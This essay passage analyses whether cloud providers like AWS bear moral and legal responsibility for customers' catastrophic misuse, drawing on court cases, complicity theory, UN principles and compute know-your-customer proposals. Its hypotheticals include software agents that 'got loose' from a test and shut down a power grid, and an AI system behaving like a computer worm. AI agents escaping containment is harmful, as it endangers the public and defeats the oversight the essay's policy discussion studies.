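Two unanimous judgments of the US Supreme Court give the view considerable legal support. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017, which killed 39 people and injured 79, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued social media companies because the Islamic State had used their platforms. They relied on a statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

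The Court rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reports. The companies had created platforms that anyone could use and had failed to keep the Islamic State off them. Justice Clarence Thomas called this "mere passive nonfeasance" and feared that a looser test would make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods. He also did not think that internet and telephone companies were culpable "merely for providing their services to the public writ large", as quoted in a summary by the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group.

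The Court based its holding on the companies' weak connection to this particular attack. It left room for liability where a plaintiff could make a strong showing of assistance and knowledge. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks might fare worse than social media companies because they know more about their customers. A person who orders one virtual machine from a website is in much the same position as a Twitter user. A company that negotiates a contract for a large part of a data centre is more like a bank's client, and the provider would find it harder to argue that it was only serving the public.

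*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, goes further in the provider's favour, because the provider had been warned. Cox, an internet service provider, kept serving subscribers whose accounts copyright owners had repeatedly flagged for illegally downloading music. A jury awarded the owners $1 billion. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court threw out the verdict because contributory infringement requires intent. A plaintiff can show intent only if the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough.

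The majority based this rule on copyright law in particular. Congress had not written secondary liability into the Copyright Act, and the justices were reluctant to extend it beyond their own precedents. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability without good reason. She warned that internet providers would now have little incentive to follow the safe-harbour rules, which include terminating repeat infringers. AWS and Google promise in their contracts to do this, so the judgment may weaken one of the few firm commitments they make.

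Another doctrine in the litigation, vicarious liability, is less favorable to cloud companies. Under it, a company can be liable for infringement it didn't know about if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Cloud customers, however, often pay by the hour, and providers reserve broad powers over them. Whether a court would call the resulting profit "direct" is uncertain, and the doctrine covers copyright infringement, not uses of computing power that cause mass death. But it shows that American law sometimes treats an unused power to intervene as relevant.

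Neither judgment settles whether a provider is morally accountable. Courts have reasons for narrow rules that are unrelated to blame, such as respect for the wording of a statute or fear that companies will cut off innocent customers to avoid lawsuits. Suppose AWS had received repeated, credible warnings that a named customer was designing a virus, and had kept billing that customer. A lawyer might cite *Cox* to argue by analogy that knowledge alone doesn't make a provider liable. Even if that argument succeeded in court, it wouldn't show that AWS was blameless for the harm to the victims.

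### What the provider must not know, or must be unable to do

The view holds if the provider either did not know of the danger or could not have prevented the harm. To count as not knowing, the provider must have had no warning about this customer, and no check it could fairly have made would have revealed the danger. Knowing only that some customers will misuse rented machines does not count as knowing of the danger, but a provider that deliberately avoided finding out cannot claim ignorance.

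On this view, the provider had no power to make the catastrophe appreciably less likely without unreasonably burdening other people. Suspending the virus designers' account might have achieved little if they could have moved to another company the same afternoon, but AWS could still have called the police.

The case of the firm that accidentally shut down the grid probably meets the condition about knowledge, since no ordinary check on a respectable customer would have uncovered a mistake in its test settings. Whether the case of the sham drug-discovery company meets it depends on how convincing the sham was. If the company had a real laboratory and real chemists, AWS could reasonably have believed its story, and only the customer would be to blame. If it had only a rented postbox and a website two weeks old, a clerk could have discovered this in an hour.

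## The view that a contract cannot settle duties owed to outsiders

On the second view, a provider cannot reduce what it owes to the public by making an agreement with a customer. AWS and the firm whose software agents shut down the electricity grid may divide the work between them however they like. The people who died when the grid failed had no part in that agreement, so neither company can use it against them. The argument has four steps:

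1. A contract alters only the claims of people who consent to it.
2. The victims of a catastrophic use did not consent to the contract between the provider and the customer.
3. The contract therefore leaves the victims' claims as they were.
4. So whatever care the provider owed the victims before it signed, it still owes them afterwards.

The second step is hard to dispute. People don't tacitly accept the terms on which companies sell computing just because they benefit from its being cheap. Hardly anyone has read those terms, and nobody can opt out of them by avoiding the cloud, since a virus would also kill people who had never touched a computer. A parliament, unlike two companies signing a contract, can change what providers owe to strangers, because it acts for the strangers too.

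The first step needs more care, because contracts often affect outsiders. A woman who sells her car no longer has to maintain its brakes, even though no pedestrian agreed to the sale, because someone else now controls the car. A contract can change the facts on which a duty depends, but it can't cancel the duty if those facts stay the same. A cloud rental changes fewer of them than a sale does, since AWS still owns and runs the machines and can switch them off.

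The argument defeats only the defence that the contract made the customer responsible for how the computing power is used. It doesn't establish how much care the provider owed the public in the first place. Someone who thinks that the customer alone is responsible for use could accept all four steps and add that the provider never owed the public anything beyond keeping its own machines secure.

### From *Winterbottom* to *MacPherson*

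Courts once treated the lack of a contract as a reason to deny outsiders compensation. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a case in England's Court of Exchequer, Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it safe. Other contractors supplied the horses and hired Winterbottom as the driver. The coach broke down because of hidden defects, and Winterbottom fell from his seat and was lame for life. He sued Wright and lost because the two had no contract with each other.

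The judges worried about where such claims would end. Lord Abinger said that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and anyone passing when the coach overturned. Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty". Baron Rolfe reasoned more carefully that the contractor had a duty to keep the coach safe, but had taken it on by contract and so owed it to the Postmaster-General, not to the driver.

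Rolfe was right about the contract, and his point helps the consent argument. If two people can't give a third person a claim just by making a bargain with each other, it would be strange if they could take one away. But it is a mistake to conclude that the driver had no claim at all because he had none under the contract. His lawyers had invited that mistake by resting his case on the contract. Lord Atkin later separated the two questions in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords case that made British manufacturers answerable to consumers. He agreed that the contract created no duty to the driver, then considered whether the contractor's relation to the driver was direct enough to create a duty of care, and thought it wasn't.

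New York's highest court had already gone further. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't inspected it. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to its own customer, the dealer. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly wouldn't be using the car, and held that Buick owed MacPherson the duty "irrespective of contract". He wrote of the duty to protect life and limb, "We have put its source in the law." *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a textbook that credits him with having "substantially abolished the privity rule" in negligence cases. Under that rule, only a party to the contract could sue.

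Cardozo also answered Alderson's worry about the fifty steps, by limiting claims according to what harm the manufacturer could foresee rather than by who had signed a contract. He required the manufacturer to know of a danger that was "not merely possible, but probable", and noted that almost anything can be dangerous if it is defective and misused.

Those limits give providers grounds to distinguish their own case. MacPherson's car was defective, whereas AWS's chips would work properly for people designing a virus, and the chance that almost any given customer will cause a catastrophe is remote. Cardozo also left open whether the makers of component parts were liable, and a provider that supplies one ingredient of a customer's project is more like the wheel maker than like Buick. *MacPherson* is good authority for the claim that duties to outsiders don't depend on a contract, but it doesn't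 show that a provider owes outsiders a duty of care over what its customers do.

### Why one party's blame does not use up another's

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on their own connection with it, and doesn't fall just because someone else is responsible too. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his murder. On this view, the phrase "shared responsibility" is misleading, because it suggests a fixed quantity, so that the more the customer has, the less is left for the provider.

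Tasks and money work like fixed quantities. If AWS patches the hypervisor, the customer doesn't have to, and if one party pays the victims in full, the other has nothing left to pay. Blame works differently, because the customer can be fully to blame whether or not AWS is also to blame.

This idea can lead to odd results. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* describes a case in which a million people knowingly act together to cause a death, each by dropping a single grain of sand. If every participant is fully responsible, there are a million murderers. Zimmerman's point doesn't require that. On his view, other people's guilt doesn't reduce one's own, but a tiny contribution might still carry little blame. Suppose it took both bullets to kill the man. Zimmerman thought each assassin was as responsible as a lone killer would be, while other philosophers think each is somewhat less responsible.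 Those philosophers would have to say the same about an assassin if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf, because their judgment depends on how much the assassin contributed, not on whether someone else is guilty.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which every company can plausibly blame another.

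The same thing can happen inside one company. At AWS, one employee might approve the drug-discovery company's request for more machines, another might notice that its address is a postbox, and a third might read the scientist's report about a virus. Zimmerman's argument doesn't help much here, because each of them may have known and controlled very little. A better response is to make it somebody's job to combine this information, after which the company has no excuse if nobody does. *What's my role?* (2024) reports that Thompson's own remedy was to create additional oversight bodies and to give conflicting responsibilities to different entities. For a provider, that would mean that the people who sell the chips don't also decide whether to suspend the buyer.

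### What engineers think they answer for

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how dividing work affects what people feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. The participants included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, ranging from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. They came from four continents, and all but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus wrote notes on each interview and met weekly to discuss themes.

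The participants readily accepted that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose buyer uses it to make gun barrels. He said he didn't know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demonstrations from other people's components thought the client who put the service into use had the final responsibility. A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry was much closer to the users, but he was glad that program managers dealt with them because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

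Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. This is a sensible way to write software, but it causes trouble when engineers treat their relations with other people as one more component that somebody else maintains. One participant said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so it wasn't part of his work. He concluded that he had no responsibility because he had not been given the task. A provider makes the same mistake if it reads an empty row in the shared-responsibility model as permission not to care. Growth made this worse. A participant who knew all his current clients expected to lose track of what they did once there were 10,000.

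A sample of 27, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common these attitudes are, and the study wasn't about people who run data centres. Its findings resemble those of *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier interview study in which industry developers who wanted to prevent harm still passed the main responsibility to their users. The participants might also have been right that these problems weren't theirs to solve.

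However, some of them behaved as though they were. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the software unethically. The virtual-reality company vetted its customers, although its technical lead worried that meeting them in person "doesn't scale". Widder and Nafus suggest building on such habits, for instance by writing obligations into contracts and having companies ask their suppliers harder questions.

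### Grading complicity

Even if a provider can be to blame alongside its customer, it would be unfair to treat AWS like the people who made the virus. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) offer a way to compare degrees of blame in *On Complicity and Compromise*. Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, started from the predicament of aid workers whose help also serves people who do terrible things. In their 2017 précis of the book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, contributors need not share the wrongdoer's aims, and it is enough that they knew, or could and should have known, that they were helping.

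How much blame the contributor deserves depends on four factors. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, combines them in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the main wrong. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution and knew that the act it served was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery, but the responsibility factor is zero, so the teller is not to blame. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm, whether the contributor could reverse it, and what part the contributor had in the plan.

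One example is the group that rents chips under the name of a drug-discovery company. Killing thousands of people with a virus is about as bad as a wrong can be, so we can set badness at 100. AWS doesn't want anyone to die, so shared purpose is zero and the second half of the formula is also zero.

The contribution is harder to estimate. Lepora and Goodin define the "centrality" of an act by taking all the ways the wrongdoer might carry out the plan, weighting each by its probability, and finding the proportion that require the act. If there is a 60 percent chance that the group uses AWS, a 25 percent chance that it uses another provider and a 15 percent chance that it buys its own chips, the centrality of AWS's help is 0.6.

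Other considerations reduce AWS's contribution. AWS has no part in the planning, and the group still has to decide to make the virus and release it. The law often treats free choices like these as breaking the link to an earlier party, although Blomberg argues that the moral link can survive them. On the other hand, AWS can stop the machines until the group finishes its design, but it can't undo its help after that. If all this reduces the contribution to, say, 0.3, the result depends on what AWS knew.

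| Situation | Responsibility | Calculation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sham is convincing and nobody has warned AWS | 0 | 0 × 100 × 0.3 | 0 |
| The sham is obvious, but AWS never checked | 0.2 | 0.2 × 100 × 0.3 | 6 |
| AWS has a credible warning and keeps billing | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 × 0.3 | 27 |

These numbers are invented, and only their order means anything. In the first half of the formula, badness multiplies everything else. A slight failure of care over mass murder therefore scores 6, while a fully knowing and voluntary contribution of the same size to a wrong a tenth as bad would score only 3. This is a reason to expect more care from providers over viruses than over spam, even though spam is far more common. Some people will find this too harsh, because the blame for a small lapse can grow without limit as the crime gets worse.

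Another defect in this version of the formula is that it doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so wanting a spammer to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a murderer to succeed. A review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, titled *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, calls the framework "a bit clunky", though useful. The reviewer puts more weight on the book's low threshold for complicity, which makes people recognise early that they have "a case to answer".

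A provider can have a case to answer without having done wrong. If the police asked AWS to leave the group's machines running for two days so they could identify its members, AWS would be knowingly helping the group design a virus, but it might well be right to do so.

Complicity also requires that someone else has done wrong. If the firm that shut down the grid had taken every reasonable precaution, there would be no wrongdoing for AWS to be complicit in. AWS could then be faulted only for its own carelessness, as Buick was.

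### The United Nations' scale of involvement

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe how companies should behave when their business is connected with harm to people, but do not impose legal liability. According to a guide from the UN human rights office, OHCHR, companies have this responsibility even where national law is missing or unenforced. The Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement in harm. The examples in the table are not the UN's own.

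| Involvement | What the company should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | AWS's own software agents shut down a grid |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains | AWS keeps renting chips to the virus designers after a credible warning |
| It has not contributed, but its products or services link it directly to the harm | Use whatever leverage it has, try to gain more, and consider leaving if it can't | AWS has carefully checked a convincing sham company and rented it chips |

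Leverage here means the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A cloud provider has plenty of it because it can switch off a customer's machines. Under the Principles, a company with the leverage to prevent or reduce a harm should use it, whereas AWS's contract states that AWS "may" do so.

The line between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it is less clear than it looks in the table. On Lepora and Goodin's account, AWS contributes causally as soon as the virus designers use its chips, whereas the UN allows that a company's product can play a part in a harm without the company contributing to it. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* accepts that a company may be causing or contributing to harm when a third party uses its product to do that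 harm. The Principles also count a company's omissions as activities. So a provider that could easily have seen through the sham but never looked has arguably contributed, while one that checked properly and was deceived is only linked.

The Principles let companies with very large numbers of business partners concentrate on the areas where the risk is greatest. This addresses an objection providers may raise, that they have far too many customers to check. OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) likewise advises technology companies to prioritize the most serious, widespread or lasting harms, and to consider how sales and contracting could lead to them. A provider following this advice would start with customers who want a thousand AI chips and ignore the person renting one virtual machine for a website.

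The UN's endorsement makes it harder for a large company to claim that nobody expects a business to care what its customers do, though it doesn't prove that the Principles are correct. A company also can't satisfy the Principles just by completing the paperwork. According to their commentary, careful checks will not by themselves fully absolve a company of liability for harm it contributed to.

### Handing the task to someone else

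Providers have a good reply, which is that a contract can help to satisfy outsiders' claims even though it doesn't change them. The owner of an office block, for example, owes visitors safe lifts and can meet that duty by hiring an engineer. Visitors can't complain that they never agreed to the arrangement, because they were entitled to safe lifts, not to the owner's personal labour. AWS could similarly say that it owes the public reasonable care and takes that care by making customers promise to run their workloads lawfully and safely.

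The reply explains why so much ordinary division of labour is legitimate. It also has a precedent in *MacPherson*, though a limited one. Cardozo noted that a landlord who lets a tumbledown house to a tenant with a duty to repair it may assume that the tenant will do so, and injured guests must seek compensation from the tenant. But he said the rule is different if the tenant will immediately use the building for public entertainment, because the landlord can then foresee that other people will get hurt.

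Whoever takes on the task must be competent, willing and equipped to do it. The owner hasn't taken care of her visitors if she hires someone who has never seen a lift motor, or an expert who wants the lift to fall or doesn't care whether it does. She also fails them if she hires a skilled and conscientious engineer but refuses to pay for a new cable.

The owner must also check now and then that these things are true. She doesn't have to inspect the cable herself, but she can't ignore a visitor who tells her that the lift dropped a metre that morning. How much she must check depends on the danger. According to the dissenting judge, the company that made MacPherson's wheel had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels without a known defect in the wood. Cardozo still held that Buick should have done "ordinary and simple tests". But an employer who buys a tool for a worker can normally trust the maker.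 BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* takes a similar approach to technology companies that sell through partners. Because these companies often can't see who ends up with their products, they need their partners to deal with the risks of misuse too.

Security passes this test fairly well. A customer who runs its own business on AWS's machines wants to keep intruders out, and it controls the operating system and the passwords. Competence is the weakest point, since surveys suggest that many customers don't fully understand what they have to do. Providers can deal with that by giving clearer instructions and better tools, which customers have reason to use.

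Deliberate misuse fails the test completely, because the customer is the danger. People designing a virus will promise not to design one, and being competent and well equipped only makes them more dangerous. AWS can't protect the public by relying on the people planning an attack to prevent it.

If a provider owes the public some care against deliberate misuse, a customer's promise not to misuse the service can't discharge that duty. A provider might object that it can reasonably trust its customers as a group, since nearly all of them are honest and it doesn't know which ones aren't. But the same is true of airline passengers, and an airport still can't screen for bombs by asking them to search their own luggage, because screening exists to catch the few who wouldn't do it honestly. The comparison doesn't prove that providers have a duty to screen. An airport has one partly because the danger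 is so great and the search so easy, and whether providers are in a similar position depends on what they can find out and who could most easily prevent the harm. A provider with such a duty could still hand the task to someone else, such as an independent body that vets large customers.

Accidents are different, because a careful customer wants to avoid them. The firm testing its own network has strong reasons not to shut down the grid, since it would face ruin and its managers might go to prison. It also knows its own settings, which AWS does not know. AWS can reasonably leave the precautions to such a firm after asking questions such as who is in charge of the test and how they will keep the agents away from other people's systems. If the answers are good and the firm still makes a mistake, AWS has a strong defence.

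The defence is weaker for workloads that nobody understands well. A conscientious firm may still lack the competence to contain a new kind of software agent, and a clean record proves little about very rare accidents, as the failure of Buick's wheel showed. Customers may also be unaware of dangers that other companies have built into what they use, a point *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes about businesses that deploy AI systems. It would keep the user primarily responsible, but would allocate responsibility among all the companies involved according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. If AWS knew that its tools for isolating a test network sometimes fail, and the firm did not, AWS couldn't rely on the firm to allow for that, whatever their contract said.

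## The view that the law should give providers duties of their own

AWS should ask a firm some questions before renting it the machines to test thousands of software agents, but it is hard to say how many questions are enough. People who agree that a provider owes outsiders reasonable care can still disagree about whether that means an hour's check on each large customer or constant monitoring of everything the customer runs. On the third view, public rules should settle this, rather than a contract or the provider's conscience, and they should demand more of a provider the more it is able to do.

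Competition makes providers' consciences an unreliable safeguard. If AWS spends three weeks investigating someone who wants a thousand chips, and a rival takes the order the same afternoon, AWS loses $7.1 million and the public is no safer. A rule that binds both companies keeps the careful one from losing business to the other. A legislature also has the political legitimacy that Cloudflare's executives said they lacked.

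### Four jobs for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out a detailed version of this proposal. They were concerned that governments were writing rules for advanced AI without a good way to check compliance, since regulators often had to rely on what developers chose to report. But the most capable models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which developers often rent. They suggested that governments use the companies that own the chips as intermediaries, much as they already use airlines. An airline has to keep a security plan, record who is travelling, check identities and refuse to carry certain people. A provider would have four similar roles.

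| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects AI models and data from intruders | Stops thieves from copying a trained model |
| Record keeper | Keeps general records of who used how much computing power | Helps investigators trace a harmful system to a customer |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and certain facts about what they run | Confirms that a customer has reported a training run large enough to need reporting |
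| Enforcer | Restricts customers who break the rules | Shuts down an AI system that behaves like a computer worm |

The first role is close to what the shared-responsibility model already gives the provider. The other three would give the provider duties in the row that the model leaves empty. The customer's responsibilities would stay the same, because Heim and colleagues want these duties to add to the rules for AI developers.

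They don't argue equally hard for all four roles. Record keeping is the easiest to justify, since providers already collect much of the information to bill customers. They would make providers enforcers only in some cases. They treat reporting to the government separately, as something the law would have to require. Under such a scheme, a public authority would interpret what AWS noticed, so AWS would not have to decide for itself which research is too dangerous to allow.

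The proposal mainly covers companies that rent out raw computing power, not services that offer a ready-made model. It also covers developers with their own data centres, who could otherwise avoid its requirements by calling their training runs internal. Without that provision, Google would have to check a start-up that rents its chips but would not have to check its own AI researchers.

### A know-your-customer scheme

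Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. They were partly concerned about a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them over the internet. At the time, US providers did not have to check who was renting such chips.

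Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, expressed as a total number of calculations, that is high enough to leave out customers who aren't developing the most capable models.
2. Each provider works out which customers exceed the threshold. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into calculations.
3. The provider verifies who those customers are, looks for fraud and keeps records.
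4. It reports any customer who matches a high-risk profile that the government has specified.
5. The government, acting through the Commerce Department, can require the provider to refuse access to customers of concern.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly, partly because developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer calculations. Its level makes a great difference to whom the scheme would catch. Take the booking of a thousand chips for 28 days, and suppose that each chip performs 10^15 calculations a second in practice. There are about 2.4 million seconds in 28 days, so the total is:

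1,000 × 10^15 × 2.4 million = 2.4 × 10^24 calculations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which is about 40 times as many. If the sham drug-discovery company made this booking, a provider that used the same threshold would not check it. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and the company would be well above that. To apply the lower threshold, a provider would have to know what data the customer was using, which Heim and colleagues say it couldn't verify without direct access to the customer's code and data. The provider could still ask the customer, and a company that says it discovers drugs is presumably working on biology.

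Customers could also stay below a threshold by splitting their work among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work together against evasion, and want the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law.

The scheme has a clear advantage over controls on chips, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall one that has left the country. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, which a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have imposed. They feared that a ban would take business from American companies and drive China to rely on its own suppliers, whose customers the United States couldn't see at all.

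### American rules since 2021

The US government first moved towards identity checks because of hackers, not AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of foreign customers.

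The department didn't propose detailed rules until January 2024. By then Biden's order had added a second duty, to report foreign customers who train highly capable models, and the proposal covered both duties. Providers would have had to run a customer-identification programme and collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment. But the duties concerned foreigners, so if the virus designers were American citizens with an American company, AWS would only have needed to establish that they were American. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of the most advanced AI.

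Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, removing the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty. The identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

California came close to adopting a broader rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given duties to anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's workload promptly. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill applied to both American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that it singled out large, expensive models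 when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The sham drug-discovery company illustrates his point. SB 53, the AI safety law California enacted in 2025, regulates developers and has no equivalent duties for cluster operators.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI, and Microsoft was still asking the federal government to require customer screening. American providers must obey export controls and sanctions, but these exist mainly to keep technology and money from particular countries and people. They wouldn't require AWS to ask an American firm how it planned to keep its software agents away from the electricity grid.

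### The European rule for hosts

The European Union took another approach in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online intermediaries and covers cloud computing as a hosting service. The Act forbids governments to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. A host is not liable for illegal material stored by a customer if it does not know about the material. Once it knows, it keeps that protection only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it. The Act also requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content.

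Another provision requires a host to inform the police or the courts promptly if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This applies whether the crime has already happened or is only likely to happen. So if a scientist sent AWS credible evidence that a customer in Europe was designing a virus to release, AWS would have to tell the authorities, whereas its own contract provides only that it "may" investigate.

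This comes close to the moral conclusion that a provider with a credible warning can't just go on billing the customer. But it doesn't require AWS to discover the danger itself, and it would not have protected the grid, because nobody at AWS had reason to suspect a crime before the agents got loose. The drafters were also thinking mainly of illegal content, such as posts and videos. A training run is less clearly information that a host stores for a customer, though a provider would struggle to justify ignoring evidence of a planned attack on that ground.

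A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge may tempt companies to avoid learning what their customers do. The Act reduces this temptation by letting hosts investigate voluntarily and in good faith without losing their protection from liability. It also combines a ban on general monitoring requirements with identity checks, since online marketplaces must collect and check basic details about the traders who sell through them. A European law could similarly require AWS to verify the identity of customers who rent thousands of chips, without requiring it to inspect their files.

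### Microsoft's proposals

Microsoft, which owns one of the largest cloud businesses, has asked for such rules since 2023. In May of that year it called for the government to license powerful AI models and the data centers that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). It also wanted companies that develop such models to carry out checks like those banks make.

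Brad Smith, the company's president, took the idea to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) suggested that companies should know their customers, their cloud and their content. Knowing their customers would require cloud operators to know who was using a highly capable model on their machines, at least for sensitive uses. He drew on the example of banking, where such checks make banks less likely to help criminals unwittingly. He added that leading cloud providers were already assessing new accounts for the risk of fraud and abuse.

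Smith also proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, should run only in licensed data centers. The operator would provide another "safety brake" in case the controls within the application failed. This requirement wouldn't have stopped the firm whose agents shut down the grid, because the agents were meant to test the firm's own network and nobody would have classed them as a system controlling critical infrastructure.

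On 8 December 2026 Smith published five proposals, one of which would require cloud providers to verify customers who want either frontier computing power or access to high-risk AI, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经's *微软(MSFT.US)呼吁立法限制“最危险”AI能力，提出五点AI监管方案* (2026). The customer check he described in 2023 concerned people using a model on the provider's machines. The new one would also cover customers who rent bare chips to train their own models. Providers would also have to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

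Smith argued that AI companies can't regulate themselves effectively while they compete for customers, according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026). This argument from competition carries some weight because his own company is one of the competitors. He also raised the concern that Chinese companies might use American clouds to rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The News International reports that he told Reuters customer checks could add a layer of protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of such a model can't control who uses it, so the company that rents out the machines may be the only one that can still check who is using it.

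Microsoft also has money at stake. It builds its own AI models and sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud, but it is still trying to catch up with the most advanced developers, according to a short item on a Chinese financial site, 中财网's *微软敦促国会立法授权监管危险AI模型* (2026). Smith's December paper raised the possibility of limiting how much computing power private companies may use to train the most advanced models, which would hold back Microsoft's rivals more than Microsoft. Open-weight models also bring its cloud business more customers. Microsoft hosts a July 2026 letter urging the US government not to restrict them prematurely, which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). A law that required checks on who rents computing power but left open-weight models free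 to download would therefore suit Microsoft.

Smith could still be right. Customer checks would cost Microsoft money and some sales, which is a reason to take the proposal seriously. The company's interest is a better reason to examine the details than to reject the proposal, because details such as where the threshold is set and who can get a licence decide which of its competitors the law would hurt.

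### Privacy, small providers and customers who leave

If the law requires providers to check customers, the state may get the records, a privacy problem that voluntary checks don't raise. A provider's record of how much computing power a customer used is harmless while only its billing department sees it. If a law gave officials access, they could learn which companies are developing AI, and some governments would use that to harass opponents or help favoured firms. Heim and colleagues admit that balancing confidentiality against risk is a critical challenge. A good law could reduce the danger by requiring providers to keep records only for large customers, delete them after a fixed time and pass on only what the law specifies. Some danger would remain, particularly in countries with weak courts.

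Rules also tend to favour large companies. AWS can spread the cost of a compliance department over a much bigger business than a new provider with a few thousand chips can. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because they would regulate only providers capable of supporting large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is reassuring about competition but less so about safety, since a $7.1 million booking would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include it would bring in smaller providers and many more customers. Supporters of the scheme should say whether they would give up the light burden or the wide coverage, since they can't have both.

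Licensing, which Microsoft proposed in 2023, is riskier for competition than customer checks are. A new provider can meet a duty to check customers by hiring someone to do it, but it can't open if the authorities refuse it a licence.

If one country has strict rules, customers can rent chips in another. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Egan and Heim were more hopeful about what the United States could do alone, because most providers were based there and the country had great influence over the chip supply. But that influence could shrink if strict rules drove customers elsewhere, so they too wanted the government to seek international agreement from the start.

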